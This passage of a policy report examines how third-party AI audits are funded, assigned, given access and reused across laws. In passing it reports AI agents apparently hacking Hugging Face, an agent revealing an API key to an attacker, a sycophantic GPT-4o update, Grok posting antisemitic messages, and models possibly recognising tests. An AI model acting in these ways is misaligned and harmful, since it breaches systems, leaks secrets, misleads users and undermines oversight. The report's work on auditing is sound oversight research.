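| The government | Taxpayers pay, including those who never use the product | Ministers may cut the budget or protect a favoured company | Meat inspection in the United States |
| The buyer | Each buyer pays for an audit or for a copy of the report | Small, but the auditor may have no access to the developer's records | Consumer Reports |

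The fees that drug makers pay the FDA show a benefit and a possible drawback of a levy. Congress introduced them in 1992, when drug makers were complaining of long waits for decisions, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and speed up its work. The agency renegotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, which critics say gives companies too much influence over their regulator.

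The Bangladesh Accord followed the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building, which killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands each paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much they bought from the country. The Accord used the money to send its own engineers into factories, so factory owners could not choose a more lenient inspector. It also published the engineers' reports.

Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays it. Suppose an audit firm earns $60,000 a year in profit from the triage vendor and expects to keep the work for five years, for a total of $300,000. If reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing the vendor by 40 percentage points, reporting it costs the firm $120,000 on average. SB 813's ban on payment by result does not remove this pressure, because the vendor can pay the agreed fee in full and hire another firm the next year.

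Penalties could offset an auditor's incentive to please the client that hires it. If an official re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $600,000, which is ten years' profit from that client. If someone else picks the auditor, the firm doesn't lose future audits by giving an unfavorable report, so a much smaller penalty will be enough.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. To stop developers from shopping for the easiest evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic would itself be subject to these evaluations, so its support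 for giving up the choice of evaluator carries some weight. However, it presents random assignment only as an option and does not say how much money the fund would need.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to buy a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants. About half the plants were randomly assigned to the new system, and the rest stayed under the old one.

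Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen numbers to suit the customer. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

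Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a median plant to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit scheme in 2015.

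The experiment tested the changes largely as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks or higher pay. Because auditors were paid more, the new audits were also not simply a cheaper version of the old ones. But the old audits missed nearly nine in ten offenders, which made them poor value at almost any price.

### What carries over to AI

A central fund should be able to pay AI auditors as easily as pollution auditors. Re-checks may work even better for AI, because a second team can run the same questions on exactly the same version of a model, if the developer keeps it, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. With only five frontier audits a year, re-checking one whole audit in five would leave four unchecked. The second team could instead repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. Judgements about a company's management are harder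 to re-check, because two competent auditors may read the same board papers differently.

Random assignment is harder when there are few audit firms. An auditor that specialises in biological weapons may be a poor choice for a cyber test, so the agency would have to draw from a small pool of suitable candidates. New auditors also need time to learn how a company works. If this costs $100,000 each time, reassigning auditors every three years instead of every year saves about $67,000 a year per developer, but each auditor then has a longer relationship with the developer.

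In a small industry, auditors also have other reasons to please a developer, which may be a future employer, a consulting client or a source of free computing credits, like those METR received from OpenAI. Random assignment removes only the hope of being hired for the next audit, so rules on jobs, side contracts and gifts matter more for AI than they did in Gujarat. A regulator with only two qualified auditors will also hesitate to suspend one, because half the audits would stop.

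Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a legal limit. AI auditors often have no such limit and must rely on judgement, which a developer can dispute more easily than a measurement. The market for triage assistants looks more like Gujarat's, with perhaps hundreds of vendors and an error rate that a second team can measure. A government could run a similar experiment in that market before applying the rules to everyone.

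### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for the ratings, but around 1970 the large agencies began charging the borrowers instead. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a rating that only one of them had bought. The change solved this free-rider problem and let everyone see the ratings, but borrowers now chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

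The arrangement failed badly with mortgage securities, which banks made by bundling home loans. A few large banks brought the agencies many of these deals and could take the next one to a competing agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded. The failure came partly from conflicts of interest and partly from the agencies' models, which badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

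The agencies had official recognition, and for decades US rules had made many investors rely on their ratings. Recognizing agencies without controlling who hires them can therefore make matters worse, because it creates demand for a good rating whether or not anyone believes it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities of this kind, much as in Gujarat. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

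Frontier AI, like the mortgage market, has a few large customers that any auditor would hate to lose. If California's IVOs come to matter in tenders and insurance contracts while developers still choose their own IVO, the IVOs will face the same pressure to keep those customers.

### Letting private regulators compete

Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private bodies do more than audit. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies, and license private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Every company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that fall short.

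Competition is supposed to lower the cost. Suppose one regulator charges the triage vendor $200,000 a year and has physicians read every test result. A competitor automates most of the reading, reaches the same error rate and charges $120,000. The vendor switches, and the first regulator has to improve. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could also attract investment and technical staff that governments struggle to get, and change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

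A regulator can also cut its price to $120,000 by doing less. The vendor may prefer that, since a lax regulator finds fewer faults and demands fewer repairs. California's senators worried about this race to the bottom, and credit ratings provide some evidence for it. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave more generous ratings, which predicted defaults less well.

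Whether competition between regulators lowers costs or standards depends on how well the government can measure the outcome. For triage, it could collect 30,000 emergency cases from each regulator's customers and compare the error rates. It cannot do this for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, because careless and careful regulators would both have perfect records for decades. Regulatory markets therefore suit ordinary products much better than the risks that most frontier AI laws address.

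Governments could also give regulators the wrong incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn how closely regulators were looking and adapt, leaving regulators with too little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss a danger they should have found, which again requires somebody else to discover the danger.

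### The case for public auditors

Governments can instead employ the auditors themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments do this by comparing nine auditing systems. These cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

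Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the auditor had to see sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Public bodies were also more involved in concentrated industries.

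Frontier AI scores high on most of these factors. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security, or test models from outside, under public supervision. They recommend paying for this with public money and industry fees.

It estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for the work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, 300 would cost $75 million a year, or $15 million for each of five developers. That is less than 0.5% of what a company at the FRONTIER Act's higher spending threshold spends on AI in an average year, but several times the price of the private audits discussed earlier. A public body could,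 however, use the same staff to write tests and re-check private auditors. Stein and colleagues call their staffing figure a rough first estimate, partly because the size of an industry may not predict how many audits it needs.

The comparison is better evidence of how governments handle audits than of which approaches work, because Stein and colleagues did not measure the nine systems' effectiveness. Governments may also have taken over some audits because of public alarm after an accident.

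Aviation also shows how public control can weaken. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public auditor that lacks staff may come to rely on the company it is supposed to check. Developers can pay AI engineers far more than most agencies can, so a government would need special pay scales as well as a budget.

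Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace private ones. A government staff of 300 might be enough for a handful of frontier developers, but it could not also examine every update from hundreds of triage vendors. Stein and colleagues accept that a large volume of audits requires private firms. For triage vendors, public staff would do more good by accrediting private auditors, assigning them to vendors and repeating a sample of their tests.

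## Giving outside evaluators access and legal protection

Even a competent, independent auditor can report only on what it has seen. If the triage vendor takes five weeks to answer each question, the auditor will learn little, no matter who chose or pays it. Access also costs both sides money, starting before anyone runs a test.

### What access costs before testing starts

Lawyers usually have to negotiate a contract before outside evaluators get access. In early 2026 METR arranged access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped structure and negotiate the agreements. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), such a contract should specify what evaluators may see, how they protect that information, how they stay independent and what legal protection they get.

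Keeping secrets adds to the evaluator's running costs. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers on a project know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for its model. Colleagues outside the project therefore can't easily help or check the work.

The developer has to set up restricted accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, often while the same staff are preparing a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests appointing one person to coordinate this work.

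Outside evaluators often have little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. An evaluator that waits two days for a working login loses 40% of a five-day test but only 10% of a 20-day one. Longer access requires more supervision from the developer, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the version tested differs substantially from the final product.

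### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator of the triage assistant can verify | The substitute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Which complaints the assistant gets wrong, and roughly how often | Waiting for errors on real patients |
| Internal workings | How close the model came to a wrong answer, and sometimes whether it recognised a test | Thousands of repeated trials |
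| Training and test records | Whether the vendor trained on the test cases or left out bad results | Writing new cases and comparing the scores |
| Staff | Who really approved an update, and whether the written procedure matches practice | Piecing the decision together from emails and release dates |

Researchers call access to outputs alone "black-box" and full access to a model's workings "white-box", with "grey-box" in between. Even with black-box access, developers can give evaluators more than customers get, such as the model's written reasoning or a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with only the public version can't easily tell whether the model is unable to do something dangerous or is refusing to do it, so the evaluator must first spend time getting past the safeguards.

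Grey-box access can replace many trials. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then picks a word. If the assistant answers with a single word, an evaluator who can read these probabilities might learn from one query that "non-urgent" has a 0.002% chance for a particular complaint. By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees only the answers would need 30,000 trials with no "non-urgent" answer to show that the chance is below 0.01%. Grey-box access saves fewer trials if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on reasoning that varies from run to run.

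Evaluators with white-box access can also examine and alter the signals inside a model, which sometimes exposes behaviour that no question had triggered. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to give the most accurate results, but it also gives a dishonest evaluator the best chance of reconstructing the model.

Access to records and staff helps investigators explain why something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, for serious incidents, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar misbehaviour. Without the training data, investigators can reproduce a fault but can only guess whether training rewarded it.

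A developer can also offer a signed statement instead of records. OpenAI once assured METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement takes very little work to provide, but the evaluator has to trust it, as in the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Rights of access and standard contracts

Most access to frontier developers still depends on their goodwill. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and could not veto the public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could remove any non-public detail about itself. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering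 claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies. By November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) had described tensions over what those evaluators could publish.

With a legal right of access, auditors would not have to bargain with developers to be let in. Illinois will require developers to give auditors the materials they need, and a New York bill, S 10373, would make large developers hire verifiers with access to unredacted material. Developers and auditors can still disagree about what an auditor "needs", so a law should also set deadlines for responses and name someone who can settle disputes quickly. These measures would add some administrative cost, but an auditor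 that charges $5,000 a day loses $50,000 in a ten-day dispute if it has no other work.

Auditors can also treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and financial auditors already do. This costs almost nothing and gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it can make the audit less accurate. Buck recalls in *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* that the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. An auditor could avoid the problem by reporting the refusal separately from its best estimate of the risk.

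Standard contracts would lower costs even where access stays voluntary. If lawyers for the two sides charge $40,000 to write an agreement from scratch and $5,000 to adapt a standard one, using standard contracts for 50 audits a year would save $1.75 million annually. The contract should set the evaluator's rights before work begins, so that the developer can't narrow them after a worrying result.

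### Secure rooms and computers

Evaluators can often examine secret material without taking a copy. Companies considering a merger do this in "clean rooms", which are closed offices or computer systems where a few people read confidential documents under strict rules. An AI evaluator could similarly read training records at the developer's office or on a laptop that the developer monitors. This protects secrets well, but the evaluator pays for travel, and vetting and escorts slow the work. If the developer also controls the evaluator's notes, readers have less reason to trust the report.

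Secure enclaves use hardware to keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions private. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Because the developer never sees the questions, the evaluator can use them again. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this from the nonprofit OpenMined, though Brundage and colleagues say that the trials so far involved only small systems that were not in regular service. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

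A government could run a shared secure facility, but the cost per audit would depend on how many audits took place there. A facility that costs $1 million a year would add $20,000 to the cost of each audit if it were used for 50 a year, or $200,000 if it were used for five. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, secure rooms on their own premises are probably cheaper for now.

### Safe harbours for researchers

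Many useful discoveries come from people the vendor never invited to test its system. A physician using an AI triage assistant through an ordinary account might find that it misreads "heartburn" and want to warn other hospitals. The vendor's terms may forbid such testing, so the physician risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but not those who look for safety flaws in AI.

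*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits if they follow established rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, which would stop the company from closing their accounts. Under the proposal, the company would not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

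Adoption since then has been patchy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, launched a template safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It covers work meant mainly to improve safety or security. Demanding payment before revealing a flaw, or copying the system to build a competitor, may count as bad faith. According to HackerOne's published text, the promise binds only the company that makes it. The triage vendor could therefore authorise tests of its assistant, but could not stop the developer of the underlying model from closing the physician's account.

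The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta declined. The promise applies to evaluators the company has admitted, so it may not help someone with an ordinary account.

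American law offers less protection. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io reviewed ten state measures on frontier AI, including the laws in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, and found that none contained a safe harbour for researchers as of 24 August 2026. Federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but nobody can enforce it in court. The US Copyright Office concluded that some common ways of testing AI do not break the ban on bypassing digital locks, but it did not create an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques could still lead to liability.

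A legal safe harbour would cost the government little more than the drafting and would let more people test at their own expense. The technical promise costs developers more because attackers can pose as researchers, so applicants have to be vetted. Vetting 500 applicants a year at $200 each would cost a developer $100,000, and people without a university or company behind them may find it hardest to qualify. But blocking everyone also hinders legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, and it had to use a model on its own computers.

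### Reporting a flaw once

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. A fault in one language model can affect every product built on it, and the researcher will not know which other vendors use the same model. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, a reporting programme at each developer and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. If 30 vendors share the fault and contacting each one takes two hours, a central body could save the researcher nearly 60 hours. The body would need staff to sort the reports and remove duplicates and mistakes before passing them on.

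Developers usually want time to repair a flaw before the public hears about it. A fixed deadline for disclosure protects users during the repair and prevents the company from suppressing the report. NIST's voluntary draft guidance recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy together with a safe harbour. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but the physician's heartburn case would fall far short of the legal threshold.

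### The stolen key and the price of security

Wider access gives attackers more places to steal credentials from. In August 2026, METR explained how attackers had obtained a key and used it to take about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently disabled the login, and an attacker asked an agent to reveal the key. METR did not notice the spending because it often runs very large tests, received no bill for the free credits and could not set a limit on the key.

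The key gave access only to public models. A key to an unreleased model, or to one without safeguards, could have led to much more harm. In May, METR accidentally left some data from private models accessible through a faulty public database tool. Attackers probed the tool but apparently missed the fault. An independent researcher found it, reported it and received a reward, which is how a safe harbour is supposed to work. Other evaluators face similar attacks. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an intruder who obtained 29 keys in October through Comet, a company that makes testing software.

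METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time engineer. If a law required every evaluator to employ two such people at $250,000 each, each evaluator would spend $500,000 a year. An evaluator with 50 contracts could cover this by adding $10,000 to each, but one with five would have to add $100,000, which is between a sixth and a third of the estimated price of the lightest frontier audit. A uniform requirement could therefore drive out small evaluators, who are already scarce.

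Governments can reduce this cost by matching security requirements to the access each evaluator has. A firm that tests triage assistants through public accounts needs strong logins and spending limits, while a firm with access to unreleased models needs isolated computers and constant monitoring. Developers should also cap spending on the keys they issue. If the thief spent evenly over the three weeks, a $50,000 cap would have stopped the theft within two days.

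### What employees can report cheaply

An employee may already know what an auditor would need months to discover. At the triage vendor, an engineer could report that the head of sales approves updates, or that a colleague deleted the worst test results. Brundage and colleagues see whistleblower protection as a backstop to audits and public disclosure, because a company usually needs several people to keep quiet if it is to deceive its auditors.

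If five employees know about a faked test and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 83%. This protection costs far less than an audit, although an agency must still pay people to investigate the tips.

Many employees stay silent about safety problems because they fear the consequences of speaking up. In surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf, 39% perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at frontier developers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't cover the triage vendor's staff, and an anonymous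 channel offers little protection in a team of four, where colleagues can easily guess who made a report.

Tips can also be misleading or incomplete. An employee may misunderstand what happened or hold a grudge, and nobody can report a fault that the whole company has missed, such as the assistant's errors in Spanish. An agency can use tips to decide where to look, but it should not treat a lack of tips as evidence that a product is safe.

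### Trade secrets, dangerous findings and control over scope

| Developer's or public's concern | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may leak trade secrets | Reading rooms, temporary accounts, logs and penalties for leaks | Travel, supervision and slower work |
| Findings may help attackers | Redaction, or publication after a repair | Buyers learn less, or learn it later |
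| The developer may steer the evaluator away from problems | Scope agreed in advance, with a right to follow new leads | More staff time, and fewer volunteers where access is optional |

The concern about trade secrets is strongest for a model's internal workings. Even word probabilities, which let evaluators run far fewer trials, can help an outsider work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another. But a record of who approved an update would rarely help a competitor, so developers have a much weaker case for withholding it.

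Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model. Evaluators can publish only the conclusion and give the details to the developer and a regulator. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which makes the evaluator's independence more important.

Control over scope is harder to deal with because developers often know best where testing would be useful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. Developers can also use this freedom to avoid awkward questions. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face incident but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report also covered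 events before and after the attack.

An evaluator that cannot widen the scope of its audit can at least publish the limits. METR began its report on the incident by stating that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those the report noted. A law could require every audit report to include such a statement and a list of the requests the developer refused. Writing both would take an auditor perhaps an hour, and a hospital could then see whether a vendor had refused to share its Spanish-language test results.

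## Accepting one check for several laws, countries and model versions

An evaluator that has negotiated access, tested a model and written a report has done work that several authorities need. Each authority may still order its own check because its law requires a separate report, it trusts only its own inspectors, or the developer has released a new version of the model.

Reuse can reduce this repetition in three ways. Regulators can accept the same report under several laws. One country's authority can accept a check made under another country's rules, which is called mutual recognition. Evaluators can reuse evidence about one model version for the next and test only what the change may have affected.

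### Five authorities and four releases a year

Suppose five authorities each require a check of the same model, and its developer releases four versions a year. A full check costs $300,000 and a partial re-check $75,000. An authority spends $10,000 to read someone else's report and decide whether to rely on it.

| Arrangement | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 20 full checks | $6 million |
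| Each authority builds on its own earlier checks | 5 full checks, 15 partial | $2.625 million |
| Authorities share reports but start afresh with each version | 4 full checks, 20 reviews | $1.4 million |
| Authorities share reports and build on earlier checks | 1 full check, 3 partial, 20 reviews | $725,000 |

For *k* authorities, *v* versions, a full check at *F*, a partial one at *P* and a review at *r*, the cost falls from *kvF* to

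*F* + (*v* − 1)*P* + *kvr*.

The 88% saving holds only if all five authorities want the same questions answered in the same depth, three of the four releases are modest updates, and a $10,000 review is enough to earn an authority's trust. If each authority also needed $40,000 of its own tests on every release, the total would rise to $1.525 million. Twenty checks are also sometimes better at finding faults than one full check and three partial ones, which the calculation does not account for.

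### What the state laws accept

California's SB 813 requires the state agency to "minimize duplicative compliance obligations" where practicable, including by accepting reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. This clause covers only the section on how the agency designates IVOs, according to the text on GovBuddy. It could save an auditor from submitting a second set of papers if a professional body had already examined its independence, but it does not require any regulator to accept an IVO's report on a model. A neighbouring clause requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards. This may save more in the long run, because authorities can exchange reports more easily when auditors use the same criteria.

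New York and California let developers report critical safety incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. A developer that does this in New York must still send the state a copy of each federal report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if the rule addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that chose the federal rule and then broke it would also be breaking the Illinois Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this provision broader than the other two states' versions. It excuses a developer from more duties, but fewer federal rules can qualify, and so far no federal rule requires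 such audits. The provision does not cover audits done under another state's law, and according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the Act's duties apply in addition to those of other laws.

These three states have little duplicated auditing to remove at present because only Illinois requires audits. New York dropped its own requirement when it amended the RAISE Act. Developers mostly repeat paperwork, and the laws are so similar that one set of documents can serve all three with small adjustments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

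Two of the four suggestions NTIA collected for managing the cost of mandatory audits would make reports easier to reuse. One is a modular system with a single board for risk assessment standards, so that agencies do not each pay to develop their own. A health regulator and a banking regulator could then accept the same module on resistance to attacks, while the first adds a module on triage and the second adds one on lending. The other is to limit auditors to specific, standard questions instead of giving them all the underlying data. Two authorities that ask the same question can share the answer. The remaining suggestions, building on companies' internal controls and helping companies comply, would make each audit cheaper but would not reduce the number of audits.

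### Whether one federal rule would save money

Congress could also remove duplication by overriding, or pre-empting, state laws. The saving depends on how much the state laws differ. If safety documents cost a developer $500,000 for the first state and $50,000 for each further state with nearly the same law, replacing three state laws with one federal law would save $100,000. If ten states each required their own $300,000 audit, replacing those with a single audit would save $2.7 million. Most of the savings from pre-emption would therefore come from avoiding laws that states have not yet passed.

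CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government's stated goal is a federal framework that overrides differing state laws and reduces companies' compliance burden. It also describes the states as laboratories, where the strictest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. Pre-emption would end some of these experiments early, perhaps before Illinois had any evidence of what yearly audits of frontier developers cost and find.

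The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

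The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer's redacted audit report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in. States would lose the power to demand another audit of this kind but could still get this report. The triage vendor would gain little, because its hospital customers would still face each state's rules on using AI in medicine.

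If state duties stopped before the federal ones began, companies would save money only because nobody was checking them. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act but asks Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Those replacements could take a while. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gives the new under secretary 180 days to write the main rules but creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The federal approach is also still undecided. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline for a different bill, which three other members of Congress published in November.

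### How other industries recognise foreign checks

The Medical Device Single Audit Program already works much like the five-authority example. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit of how a manufacturer controls quality. The programme began full operation in 2017 after a three-year pilot.

The regulators first agreed on what auditors would examine, starting from ISO 13485, an international quality standard for device makers, and listing each country's extra requirements alongside it. They also adopted a common scale for grading failures. To maintain trust, they assess the audit firms, watch some audits in person and require early warning of serious problems. Each regulator still decides whether a device may go on sale, and the American regulator, the FDA, can still inspect a factory when it has cause for concern.

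Regulators can take decades to trust each other's checks. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's inspections of drug factories after a three-year transition. The plan stalled, partly because the FDA had to assess the inspectors in every EU country. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017, and the FDA finished its assessments in 2019.

Recognition can also end for political reasons. In May 2021, the EU declined to update its medical device agreement with Switzerland as wider negotiations between them collapsed. Swiss makers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products. Their trade association estimated the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

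The worst failures have concerned safety. A certificate from one notified body lets a company sell a medical device throughout the EU. The German body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly used cheap industrial silicone. By the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010, surgeons had given the implants to about 300,000 women in some 65 countries. American inspectors had visited the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about how it made another type of implant.

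Aviation authorities rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's own country, based on minimum standards that date back to a 1944 international convention. This spares Boeing and Airbus from a full certification in every country where airlines fly their planes. It also led authorities around the world to rely largely on the American approval of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. The EU's regulator then did its own review and cleared the plane about two months after the American regulator.

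### Joint government tests of AI models

Governments have begun to test AI models together, but their arrangements are less developed than the one for medical devices. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before release. The two institutes and Singapore's also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to make their methods more consistent. Joint tests can save a developer from explaining its model several times and let institutes share specialists. The savings are smaller when each institute still runs its own tests, and joint testing alone does not oblige a regulator to accept the results.

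The EU's AI Act lets an assessment body outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. Negotiators would need common standards first, as the device regulators did. They would also have to agree on how to handle secret findings, since a government may refuse to send another country details of how a model helps with weapons.

Authorities could start by accepting each other's measurements while still deciding for themselves whether a system passes. If a laboratory in Singapore found that the triage assistant missed 14 of 400 emergencies, a British regulator could use that figure and apply its own limit. The two countries would still have to agree on how to count a missed emergency.

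### Which changes call for a new check

| Change to the triage assistant | What earlier evidence still shows | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the nurse's screen | How the model rates patients | Whether nurses notice urgent ratings |
| Support for Portuguese, with the same model and instructions | Error rates in the other languages | Emergencies described in Portuguese |
| New instructions that ask for shorter answers | Which cases the model could handle before | Error rates in every language |
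| Permission to order blood tests | How it rates patients when it cannot act | Every action it can take, including under attack |
| A new underlying model | The vendor's procedures and the quality of the test cases | Nearly everything else |

California's law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the term, so the developer has to make the first judgement about whether a change qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to set criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, a change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

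A test based on effects suits language models because a small change can have a large effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, although the company's tests and a trial with users had looked good. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for hours. xAI blamed a change to the surrounding software, not the model. An evaluator that checked only whether the weights had changed would have seen no reason to test Grok again.

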